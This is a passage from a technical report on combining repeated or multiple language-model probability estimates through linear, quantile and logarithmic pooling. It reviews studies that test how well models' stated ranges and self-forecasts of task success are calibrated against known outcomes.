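Independent sampling can still recover the model's own beliefs. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *LLMs are Overconfident* that each answer reflects only a random slice of the distribution the model has inferred. If the slices are independent, the 5th percentile of many stated 5th percentiles approaches the 5th percentile of the whole inferred distribution. That distribution may be centred on the wrong value.

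### The effective number of draws

The cost of dependence can be expressed as a number of lost draws. Let n errors each have variance V, and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rV. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

V × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

An average of m independent draws would have variance V/m. The two are equal when

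m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the effective number of draws. With n = 20 and r = 0.95, it is 20/19.05, or about 1.05. As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Draws | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.05 |
| 200 | 200 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 2 | 1.05 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 turns two hundred draws into fewer than ten.

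Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves the formula for repeated attempts at a task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies it to repeated ratings by a model. On one benchmark, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

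The formula also shows how large an error A's answers could share despite their small spread. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the spread between answers reflects only 5% of the total variance. The medians have a variance of 4.7, so the total would be about 95 and the shared part about 90, which is a standard deviation of 9.5 points. It would then be ordinary for the average to miss the true rate by 12 points. Averaging the twenty answers would have reduced the typical error only from 9.7 points to 9.5.

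Adding an answer from another model can improve the estimate more than adding many answers from the same model. Suppose A and a third model, C, make equally large errors, and that the correlation is 0.95 between the errors of two answers from A but only 0.5 between the errors of an answer from A and one from C. One answer from each is then worth 1.33 independent draws, while no number of answers from A alone is worth more than 1.05. Ten answers from each are worth 1.37, so nearly all of the benefit of adding C comes from its first answer.

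### Three pooling rules

So far the evaluator has averaged only medians. To combine whole triples, she needs a pooling rule.

The *linear pool* averages the probabilities of the individual distributions. To find its probability that B's rate is below 40%, she averages the probabilities that the individual answers assign to rates below 40%:

F(x) = [F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x)] / n.

*Quantile averaging* sets each quantile of the combined distribution to the average of the corresponding stated quantiles. For example, the combined 25th percentile is the average of the stated 25th percentiles.

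The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the individual densities, each raised to a weight, and rescales the result so that its total probability is 1:

f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ.

This is a geometric average if the weights are 1/n, whereas with weights of 1 each answer counts as a separate piece of evidence.

Suppose three answers give the quartiles of B's success rate as (30, 40, 50), (35, 45, 55) and (50, 60, 70). Quantile averaging uses only these numbers. The other two rules need complete distributions, which the quartiles don't determine, so we assume each answer describes a normal distribution. The lower and upper quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.674 standard deviations from its mean, so each answer has a standard deviation of 14.8 points and a variance of 220.

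Cooke (2022) shows in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the variance of a linear pool is the mean of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. The means here are 40, 45 and 60, and their variance is 72, so the pool's variance is 292 and its standard deviation is 17.1. If the pool were normal, its interquartile range would be 23.1 points. Calculating the quartiles directly from the averaged probabilities gives an interquartile range of 23.3 points.

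Logarithmic pooling with unit weights adds the precisions (inverse variances) of normal distributions. Pooling three distributions with equal variance therefore cuts the variance to a third, and the interquartile range shrinks from 20 points to 20/√3, or about 11.5.

| Rule | 25th | 50th | 75th | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 36.6 | 48.1 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Quantile averaging | 38.3 | 48.3 | 58.3 | 20.0 |
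| Logarithmic pool, weights of 1/3 | 38.3 | 48.3 | 58.3 | 20.0 |
| Logarithmic pool, unit weights | 42.6 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 11.5 |

All the pools are centred on about 48%, but the widest range is twice as wide as the narrowest.

In this example, only the linear pool widens when the answers disagree more. If the third answer had been 70, 80, 90, the linear pool's interquartile range would have widened to about 34 points, while the ranges from the other pools would have kept the same widths. The logarithmic pool with unit weights would then have run from 49 to 61, a range that contains none of the three answers' centres (40, 45 and 80).

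The rules also treat narrow answers differently. Suppose one answer has an interquartile range of 10 points and another has one of 50. Quantile averaging gives a combined range of 30 points, while the logarithmic pool with unit weights gives 9.8. In the logarithmic pool, the narrow answer has 25 times the influence of the wide one, because precision depends on the inverse square of the width. A single overconfident answer can therefore dominate the pool. If even one answer assigns zero probability to a value, the logarithmic pool does too.

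If each stated range in A's twenty answers extends 15 points on either side of its median, the combined interquartile range is 30.1 points wide under the linear pool, 30 under quantile averaging, and 6.7 under the logarithmic pool with unit weights. The logarithmic pool's range runs from about 47% to 53%, so it excludes a true rate of 62%, which the other two ranges include.

### The logarithmic pool and shared error

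Multiplying densities with unit weights is exactly right under one set of assumptions, as Zou and Liu prove for language models that state normal distributions. Let answer k have mean m_k and variance s_k. Suppose that m_k equals the true value θ plus a normal error with variance s_k, that the errors are independent, and that the evaluator initially considers all values of θ equally plausible. By Bayes' rule, her distribution after seeing n answers is proportional to the product of

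exp(−(m_k − θ)² / (2s_k))

over all the answers. Completing the square turns this product into a normal distribution whose precision is the sum of the individual precisions and whose mean is the precision-weighted average of the m_k. That is the logarithmic pool with unit weights. If all the variances equal s, its variance is s/n.

Now add a shared error b to every answer. The pool's mean approaches θ + b as answers accumulate, while its variance is still s/n and shrinks towards zero. A range of any fixed level contains θ only if

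n × (b + average remaining error)² / s

is below a constant set by the level. The average remaining error tends to zero, so this expression grows roughly in proportion to n and eventually exceeds any constant. The probability that the range contains the truth falls to zero, and the pool becomes confidently wrong.

This happens quickly with realistic numbers. If A answers 35%, 50% and 65% every time and B's true rate is 62%, the logarithmic pool's 50% range excludes that rate once two answers are pooled, and its 95% range excludes it once fourteen are.

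In a simulation with a shared bias, Zou and Liu found that the pool's 90% ranges contained the truth 70% of the time with one draw and 33% with ten. The 90% range of a normal distribution with the linear pool's mean and variance contained it 99% of the time, so that range was too wide. They also tried a hierarchical pool, which gives each base model its own bias. With M models, its variance can't fall below the variance of those biases divided by M, however many draws each model supplies. Its coverage was the intended 90% when it used the true variance of the biases. With that variance estimated from only two groups, coverage fell from 86% to 68% as the number of draws increased. The hierarchical pool also doesn't correct an error common to all the models.

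An overconfident pool can also worsen an estimate based on real attempts. Suppose the evaluator uses the pooled answers as a prior and then updates it with B's measured results. Zou and Liu calculate that additional answers improve the final estimate as long as the pooled variance s/n is larger than the squared error of the pool's mean. After that, more answers make the estimate worse because the prior outweighs the data. For answers of 35, 50 and 65 and a true rate of 62%, the turning point comes between the third and fourth answers.

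### Calibrated forecasts, uncalibrated average

The linear pool is too wide when forecasters are calibrated and know different things, though it would look like the safe choice if shared error were the only concern.

If a forecaster is calibrated, the percentiles at which the true values fall in its distributions are spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many questions. The linear pool averages probabilities, so the true value's percentile in the pool is the average of its percentiles in the individual distributions. When those percentiles differ, their average tends to be closer to 50, so the true value falls in the pool's central half more than half the time.

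*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) gives a short proof of this. Percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12. Averaging several such percentiles gives a smaller variance unless they are perfectly correlated, which here would mean that the forecasts are identical. The result holds for any number of forecasts and any positive weights. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) had already shown that, for probabilities of single events, any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness. It proposes passing the pooled probabilities through a curve fitted to past cases, which is one way to correct the excess width.

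For example, suppose each model's success rate equals 50% plus two independent deviations, one for skill with tools and one for skill with long documents, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. One forecaster knows only the tool deviations, and another knows only the document deviations. Each states a normal distribution centred on 50% plus the known deviation, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and both are perfectly calibrated. The true rate's percentiles in the two distributions are then independent, and their average lies between 25 and 75 in 75% of cases. This average is the true rate's percentile in the linear pool, so the pool's 50% ranges contain the true rate 75% of the time. The 50% ranges from quantile averaging contain it 66% of the time, and those from the logarithmic pool with unit weights contain it the correct 50% of the time.

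Even the logarithmic pool loses information here. If the forecasts are centred on 60% and 65%, they deviate from 50% by 10 and 15 points, and the true rate must be 75%. All of these rules put the centre at about 62.5%, because they average two forecasts that each contain half of the relevant information. Gneiting and Ranjan note that combining the information itself would be ideal, but this is often impossible when forecasters reveal only their distributions.

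Repeats from one model contain no such separate information. They hardly differ, so pooling them linearly adds little width. The pooled range for A's twenty answers is only 0.1 points wider than the range for a single answer.

### The case for averaging quantiles

*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compares the linear pool with quantile averaging. The two have the same mean, but the quantile average always has the lower variance, which helps if the linear pool is too wide. In forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, quantile averaging did better whether the linear pool was underconfident or overconfident.

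*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), a later theoretical analysis, partly supports this. It finds that the linear pool's underconfidence is proportional to the expected disagreement between the forecasts. Under certain conditions, quantile averaging removes some of the excess width without becoming overconfident. However, it is not fully calibrated either, which would require that whenever the pool states a particular distribution, the true values follow that distribution.

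Cooke's evidence, by contrast, favors the equally weighted linear pool over quantile averaging. He compared pooling rules in 49 studies in which 530 experts had assessed 580 quantities with known true values. For each study, he tested whether the pool's stated probabilities were compatible with the true values. At the 5% level, the test rejected quantile averaging in 28 studies and the linear pool in only 2. Only 140 of the 530 individual experts would have passed the same test. Passing is weak evidence of good calibration because each study had so few known values (often about ten), but Cooke applied the same test to both rules on the same data.

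The linear pool was more accurate than quantile averaging, but its distributions were wider. Cooke's measure of informativeness, which is higher for more concentrated distributions, averaged 0.49 for the linear pool and 1.03 for quantile averaging. When he multiplied accuracy by informativeness, the two methods' average scores were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.14.

The two rules differ most when forecasters disagree strongly. Disagreement widens the linear pool's range, which makes it too cautious if the individual ranges are about right but compensates for overconfidence if they are too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this compensation partly explains the linear pool's success in practice. Overconfidence alone doesn't determine which rule is better, since quantile averaging did better on the economic forecasts even when the linear pool was overconfident.

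An evaluator worried about outliers can use a median instead of the average. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) recommends taking the median of the stated probabilities at each value, and reports better calibration than the linear pool when experts are independent and well calibrated. For the three example triples, the result is the middle answer, 35, 45, 55, and it would stay the same if the third answer changed to 70, 80, 90.

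### Matching the rule to the errors

The table shows how often each rule's combined 50% range would contain the true rate. It assumes twenty answers with normal errors of equal spread, where every pair of errors has the same correlation r. In the upper half, each answer's stated range has the right width for a single answer. In the lower half, each range is half as wide as it should be, so a single answer's 50% range contains the true rate only 26% of the time.

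| Stated ranges | r | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Logarithmic pool, unit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right width | 0 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 50% |
| Right width | 0.5 | 74% | 65% | 16% |
| Right width | 0.95 | 52% | 51% | 12% |
| Half as wide | 0 | Over 99% | 87% | 26% |
| Half as wide | 0.5 | 57% | 36% | 8% |
| Half as wide | 0.95 | 29% | 27% | 6% |

The logarithmic pool with unit weights is right only if the errors are independent and the stated widths are correct. Repeated answers from one model are unlikely to have independent errors, so the evaluator should not multiply A's twenty distributions together.

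If she knows r from questions with known answers, she can correct the weights. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) models sources whose errors are normal and dependent. In the simplest case, where all variances and correlations are equal, the correct result is a logarithmic pool in which each answer has a weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)r). The weights add up to the effective number of draws. This pool's range would contain the truth 50% of the time in all three rows of the table's upper half. With r = 0.95, the combined range for A's twenty answers would be 29.3 points wide, only slightly narrower than the 30 points for a single answer.

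If she doesn't know r but all the answers come from one model, the linear pool and quantile averaging give nearly the same result. Quantile averaging is more convenient because it needs no assumption about the distributions' shape. It removes most of the sampling noise from the stated quartiles, and she should treat the result as one answer. If A's ranges are too narrow, pooling leaves them too narrow, because highly correlated answers differ too little to widen the pool.

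With different models or experts, the choice of pooling method depends more on their individual calibration. If each source's range is about right, quantile averaging overstates the uncertainty less than the linear pool does. If the sources are overconfident and disagree, the linear pool is safer, as the 57% and 36% in the table illustrate. But its width depends on how much the sources disagree, so its coverage would match the declared level only by chance.

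## Tests of stated ranges against known answers

Pooling A's twenty answers barely changes the width of the stated ranges, so the evaluator still has to find out whether to trust ranges like 35 to 65. Researchers can check this only where they know the true value, and few have done so with success rates. Most tests use other quantities, such as health statistics or rough physical estimates.

### Predicting agents' success rates

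Lorenz and Fritz come closest to addressing the evaluator's question. Their method, Scalable Delphi, copies a procedure in which human experts give estimates with written reasons, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise. Language models play both the experts and the mediator who writes the summary. To test success rates, Lorenz and Fritz used a shorter version with no mediator and no revision. Five personas each answered once, and the mean of their answers was the panel's estimate. In this report's terms, that is five runs without repeats. Each persona also gave a plausibility range.

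The true values came from the published results of three cybersecurity benchmarks. BountyBench covers 10 agents on detecting, exploiting and patching flaws in real software. Cybench covers 20 agents on 40 hacking puzzles from professional competitions. CyberGym covers 23 agents that try to trigger 1,507 known vulnerabilities. Lorenz and Fritz hid one success rate at a time, showed the panel all the others along with descriptions of the agents, and asked for an estimate of the hidden rate. In one example, a panellist reasoned that GPT-4o was probably weaker than Claude Opus 4 (38%) but clearly stronger than o3-mini (22.5%), and estimated about 30%.

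The table gives the correlation between predicted and true rates, the mean absolute error and the expected calibration error. Both errors are in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | Llama-4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Correlation, Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Correlation, CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
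| Mean absolute error, BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Mean absolute error, Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Mean absolute error, CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Calibration error, BountyBench | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Calibration error, Cybench | 4.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Calibration error, CyberGym | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

Predicting the mean of the other agents gives errors of 12.3, 20.0 and 16.7 points on the three benchmarks, so the panels did better than this baseline. Llama-4 Maverick, the only one of the five without extended reasoning, did much worse than the rest on Cybench.

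The BountyBench correlations overstate the panels' skill. Detection rates run from 0 to 12.5% and patching rates from 25 to 90%, so a forecaster who knew only the average for each type of task would reach a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71. The baselines are also weak because they ignore all public information about the agents. A simple regression on the agents' scores elsewhere might have come closer to the panels' accuracy.

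### A good centre and an unknown width

To calculate the expected calibration error, Lorenz and Fritz sort the predictions into ten bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). They find the gap between the average prediction and the average true rate in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more tasks. Overestimates and underestimates within the same bin cancel out.

Suppose a panel predicts 50% for two agents whose true rates are 40% and 60%. The calibration error is zero, although each prediction is off by 10 points. Ranges of 45% to 55% would miss both true rates and ranges of 35% to 65% would contain both, but the calibration error would be zero either way because the formula doesn't use the ranges. The low values in the table therefore support the panels' central predictions but not the widths of their ranges.

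Even for the centres, the evidence is stronger on one benchmark than on the others. Lorenz and Fritz simulated a perfectly calibrated panel to see how large a calibration error luck alone could produce. On the two benchmarks with 40 tasks per rate, the limit was about 4 or 5 points, and every model's error was within it. On CyberGym the limit was 0.6 points and every model's error exceeded it, so there was a small but real miscalibration. It was largest for the best agent, whose true rate was above all the rates the panel had seen. The limit for the smaller benchmarks is probably too generous, because the simulation treats each result as an independent coin flip, whereas real agents face the same 40 tasks and pass or fail many of them consistently.

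The only evidence about the widths of the ranges is their coverage, which was 39 to 80%, and no target level was declared for comparison. These figures are also imprecise, because with 20 agents the standard error would be 11 percentage points if true coverage were 50%, and using five personas on one model adds little independent information.

The errors can be used to estimate how wide good ranges would have been. If errors are normal with a mean absolute error of 5 points, a calibrated 25th-to-75th percentile range extends about 4 points on either side of the estimate, and a 90% range about 10. In that setting, A's range of 35 to 65 would be more than three times too wide and would contain the true rate about 98% of the time. But the panels relied heavily on results from comparable models, and the evaluator showed A none.

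### What the accuracy depends on

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test while withholding information from the panel. In the barest condition, the panel saw only numbers with anonymous labels. Other conditions added a description of the benchmark, the names and descriptions of the agents, or both. The correlations here are calculated within each type of task.

| Information | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
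|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Full | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Most of the gain came from knowing which agents the numbers belonged to. Descriptions of the benchmark alone hardly helped. One panellist who saw only the numbers noticed that the rates rose in steps of 2.5 to 5 points and filled an apparent gap with 32.5%.

The negative correlations follow from the design. Hiding a strong agent lowers the average of those that remain, and hiding a weak one raises it. A forecaster who always states the average of the visible rates would therefore have a correlation of exactly −1 with the true rates. Uninformed guesses near the middle might produce values such as −0.22 and −0.40.

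Lorenz and Fritz score this experiment by correlation, which does not show whether the panels widened their ranges when they had less information, as calibrated forecasters would.

The models might also have remembered the published results. BountyBench and CyberGym appeared after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended, but an early version of Cybench appeared before. Lorenz and Fritz asked both models to state each agent's Cybench score from memory, without any other results. GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average, hardly better than guessing the mean, and Opus 4.1 by 13.4. In the full test, their errors were 4.5 and 4.9 points. For agents whose results came out after each model's cutoff, the errors rose to 5.3 and 6.7 points. These increases were within the noise, though the subsets contained only 11 and 8 agents. The two models' accuracy therefore probably didn't come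 from remembering exact scores. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 came out after all three benchmarks, so the dates don't rule out that they remembered the results.

### Without comparable results

Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, ran a harder test. They asked eight models to predict the performance of causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer from data which variables influence which. Three of the four performance measures (precision, recall and F1, which combines the two) lie between 0 and 1, like success rates. The fourth counts the errors in the inferred network. They ran each of four algorithms 100 times on resampled data from each of 13 datasets and took the mean as the truth. The prompts described the problem but supplied no measured results for similar cases.

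The models' ranges contained the true mean in 15.9% of the 1,664 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 39.4%, and the other seven models were between 5.8% and 15.4%. Venkatesh and colleagues averaged the endpoints over three wordings of the prompt, so, as with quantile averaging, disagreement between the wordings did not widen the final ranges.

They emphasise that random ranges, with coverage of 36.5%, did better than seven of the eight models. This is only limited evidence against the models, because random ranges get their coverage from being wide. If both endpoints are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, the range is 33 points wide on average and contains a true value of 0.5 half the time. The comparison still shows that the models' ranges were too narrow given how inaccurate their estimates were.

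Coverage also fell as the problems grew, from 20.3% on 12-variable networks that Venkatesh and colleagues generated to 6.2% on 60-variable ones, even though the average range became seven times wider. Some of that widening is automatic, because a larger network leaves room for more errors. They attribute the decline to the models' reliance on memorisation, since large artificial networks resemble nothing in the training data. But larger networks may simply be harder to predict, and Claude, the best model, did better on the artificial datasets than on the well-known ones.

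Together with the anonymised panels of Lorenz and Fritz, these results suggest that the evaluator should give A the names of other models and their measured success rates on the same tasks. Without this information, she has little reason to trust the centre or the width of A's stated range.

### Ranges with a declared level

Other researchers declared a level in the prompt, which makes overconfidence measurable, but they asked about quantities other than success rates.

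Epstein and colleagues built FermiEval from estimation questions used in a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is an exponent of ten, in this case 13. They tested three small, inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model) on 500 questions and asked for ranges at the 90, 95, 99 and 99.8% levels. On average, the 99% ranges contained the true answer 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so coverage hardly changed with the level requested.

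The Winkler score is the width of the range plus a penalty for misses. At level 1 − α, the penalty is 2/α times the distance between the truth and the nearest endpoint. The score equals 2/α times the sum of the two endpoints' pinball losses. GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 27.9 at the 90% level to 55.6 at 95% and 237.6 at 99%, while the multiplier rose from 20 to 40 to 200. The scores grew almost in proportion to the multiplier, which suggests that penalties for misses made up most of the score and that the misses barely shrank as the requested level rose. A calibrated forecaster would have stated much wider ranges at 99% than at 90%.

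Larger models with more time to reason also give ranges that miss the true answer too often. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% ranges on 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, such as what percentage of people in Germany are extremely conscientious. Nine of the models could reason before answering, and Hobor and colleagues tested these at low, medium and high effort where the model allowed it. For every combination of model and effort, between 9 and 44% of the ranges contained the true answer. More capable models did better, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 9.5% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

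Across the nine models, the ranges became significantly wider relative to the estimates as reasoning effort increased, but coverage did not change significantly. Some comparisons between effort levels are unreliable because the models answered different questions at different levels. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions, mostly because it ran out of tokens, and the questions it did answer were probably easier.

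Coverage was low partly because the ranges were centred on the wrong values. On percentages from an American health survey, the models' median prediction was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. The models shared this error, so collecting more answers would not remove it. Web search did not reliably correct the centres either. In a small trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled with search and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 77%. GPT-5.2 appeared to improve, but not significantly.

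The models in *QuantSightBench* did better, but their 90% ranges still contained the outcome less than 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors. Differences in the questions may matter as much as differences between the models, so these figures don't show that newer models would also do better on Hobor and colleagues' questions.

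### Whole distributions

Asking a model for a whole distribution lets us test its calibration at every quantile, not just at the two ends of a range. In OpenEstimate, Renda and colleagues elicited distributions for 178 averages and proportions from data on jobs, companies and health. They combined conditions at random to define quantities such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The true values are easy to calculate from the data but unlikely to appear in any training text. Six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o4-mini, each chose a normal, lognormal or Beta distribution and stated its parameters.

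As a baseline, Renda and colleagues updated a nearly flat prior with five records drawn at random from the relevant group. They compared the distributions using the continuous ranked probability score, which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles. o4-mini's loss was 2.42 times the baseline's for jobs, 1.17 times for health and 1.01 times for companies. Most of the other models did somewhat worse.

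How well a model's estimate compares with one from a small sample depends heavily on the subject. In the health data, o4-mini's central estimate was closer to the truth than an estimate from five records for 74% of the questions, but closer than an estimate from thirty records for only 38%. For jobs, the figures were 37% and 9%. For companies, both were 51%, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, so even thirty records give a poor estimate of the average.

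An inaccurate distribution can still be useful as a prior. When Renda and colleagues updated o4-mini's distributions with five records, the resulting estimates were better than those from a nearly flat prior and the same records for about 70% of the questions in every subject. With thirty records, the advantage disappeared for health but not for jobs or companies. An evaluator with only a few attempts by model B might also benefit from using A's distribution as a prior, provided that it is not so narrow that the data barely change it.

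Renda and colleagues also counted how many true values fell in each quarter of the stated distributions. For every family of models, the lowest quarter contained too many, so the models tended to overestimate. For companies, the highest quarter also contained too many, so those distributions were too narrow. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.3 standard deviations of the mean. For the best models, capturing 80% of the true values took between 1 and 2.5 stated standard deviations. These models were overconfident about health and companies but underconfident about jobs. A model's stated uncertainty was a useful guide to its error in the health data, but not reliably elsewhere.

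Hobor and colleagues found underestimation, in contrast to the overestimation here, on health data from the same survey but with different questions and models. A correction learned on one set of questions might therefore push estimates on another set in the wrong direction.

### Stated ranges against repeated guesses

The evaluator could ask A for a single best guess many times and use the spread of the guesses instead of A's stated ranges. FermiEval comes closest to comparing these two methods directly. Besides requesting ranges, Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer with only an integer and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 would approach these same frequencies.

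To build a range, they added the most probable integers one by one until the total probability exceeded the target, then took the lowest and highest as the ends of the range. Suppose the model gives the exponent 6 a probability of 45%, 7 a probability of 30%, 5 and 8 each 10%, and 12 the remaining 5%. The 90% range is 5 to 8. The 99% range must also include 12, so it runs from 5 to 12.

| Level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, from guesses | Winkler score, stated | Winkler score, from guesses |
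|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The ranges built from guesses had much better coverage at every level. At the 90% level, however, their score was worse, so the penalty for extra width outweighed the benefit of fewer misses. In part of this analysis, Epstein and colleagues flattened or sharpened the probabilities with a temperature chosen on 500 training questions, so samples without this adjustment might not do as well.

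This is the reverse of A's case, where the guesses span 3 points and the stated range spans 30. GPT-4o-mini had to answer without reasoning first, on questions where it could easily be wrong by several powers of ten. A model that reasons first may reach nearly the same number every time, even when that number is wrong. The FermiEval result shows that guesses can be more informative than stated ranges, but not that this holds for reasoning models or for success rates. Hobor and colleagues name repeated queries as an approach they did not test.

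Other evidence favours asking a model for the distribution. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, cite work by Hopkins, Renda and Carbin in which models asked repeatedly for random numbers did not produce reasonable distributions. They describe the quartile method used with human experts, but asked their models for the parameters of a distribution instead. They set the temperature to zero, so repeated queries mostly gave the same answer and the spread of answers was uninformative.

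Their results also show how arbitrary a stated width can be. They elicited Beta distributions for 25 proportions and probabilities and added each distribution's two parameters, which gives roughly the number of observations it represents. These totals varied more between models than between subjects. Mistral 7B sometimes gave a first parameter of 1,000 or more. A Beta(1000, 1000) distribution, equivalent to having observed about two thousand attempts, has quartiles of 49.2% and 50.8%.

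In a separate test, Selby and colleagues elicited distributions of December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities and compared them with weather records. In many cases, a simple statistical model given only two real observations, the minimum possible, made better predictions than the elicited distributions. These distributions describe variation between days, so they resemble the spread of success rates across tasks more than the uncertainty about one overall rate.

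### Quartiles of success rates

No published study appears to have asked language models for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of success rates and counted how many true rates fell between the 25th and 75th. Lorenz and Fritz tested ranges for success rates, but without a declared confidence level. Renda and colleagues tested these percentiles for other quantities, and mostly calculated them from stated parameters. They also tried requesting the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles directly from GPT-4o and o4-mini, and found no consequential difference in accuracy or calibration. Asking for quartiles is therefore unlikely to remove the overconfidence by itself.

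Coverage measured at higher levels gives a rough estimate of how often a 25th-to-75th percentile range would contain the truth. If the stated distributions and the errors are both normal, and a model's distributions are too narrow by the same factor at every level, that factor can be calculated from the measured coverage and used to calculate the estimate.

| Test | Declared level | Measured coverage | Implied coverage of a 50% range |
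|---|---|---|---|
| *QuantSightBench*, best model | 90% | 79% | 39% |
| *QuantSightBench*, worst model | 90% | 62% | 28% |
| FermiEval, GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 63% | 29% |
| FermiEval, GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 59% | 22% |
| FermiEval, GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 64% | 19% |
| Hobor and colleagues, best result | 95% | 44% | 16% |
| Hobor and colleagues, worst result | 95% | 9% | 3% |

All of these are below 50%, but the three rows for GPT-4o-mini differ. If its ranges came from one normal distribution that was too narrow, they would imply the same coverage at every level. A model may give much the same range for "90%" as for "99%", and such data can't show what quartiles it would give. For the best models in OpenEstimate, the same conversion gives 27% to 61%, depending on the subject.

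A direct test would not be difficult. Lorenz and Fritz hid 73 success rates across their three benchmarks, and the same design would work with a prompt that asks for quartiles. If the 73 results were independent, the measured coverage would have a standard error of about 6 points, small enough to distinguish calibrated ranges from ranges that contain the truth only 30% of the time.

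## Tests of models forecasting their own success

Several groups have checked the probability a model gives that it will complete a task. In the most complete version of this test, researchers ask the model for its forecast repeatedly, then have it attempt the task many times to measure the true success rate. Nobody appears to have checked a more complex forecast, the quartiles a model gives for a success rate.

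### Five estimates and 32 attempts

Suvarna and colleagues ran this version in October 2026 with two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and its further-trained variant Tmax-9B, and the much larger GLM-5.2. The tasks came from two command-line benchmarks, OpenThoughts-TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). For each model and task, they did the following:

1. Show the model the task instruction, without access to the environment, and ask for the probability that it will complete the task. The model replies with a single number.
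2. Ask five times at a temperature of 1.0 and average the answers.
3. Let the model attempt the task 32 times, each time in a fresh environment, and count attempts that end in an error as failures.
4. Subtract the share of successful attempts from the average estimate.

The model's overconfidence is the mean of these differences over all tasks. In the table, the predicted rate is the success rate plus the overconfidence.

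| Benchmark | Model | Success rate | Predicted | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but not by as much as their success rates fell.

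The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Suvarna and colleagues scored each average estimate against all 32 single outcomes, so these figures include chance variation between attempts. All three models did worse than a constant forecast of their overall success rate for every task, which would have scored 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. Subtracting each model's average overconfidence from its estimates would improve the scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, roughly level with the constant forecast. The estimates therefore contained little usable information about which tasks a model would solve, though rescaling them might recover more.

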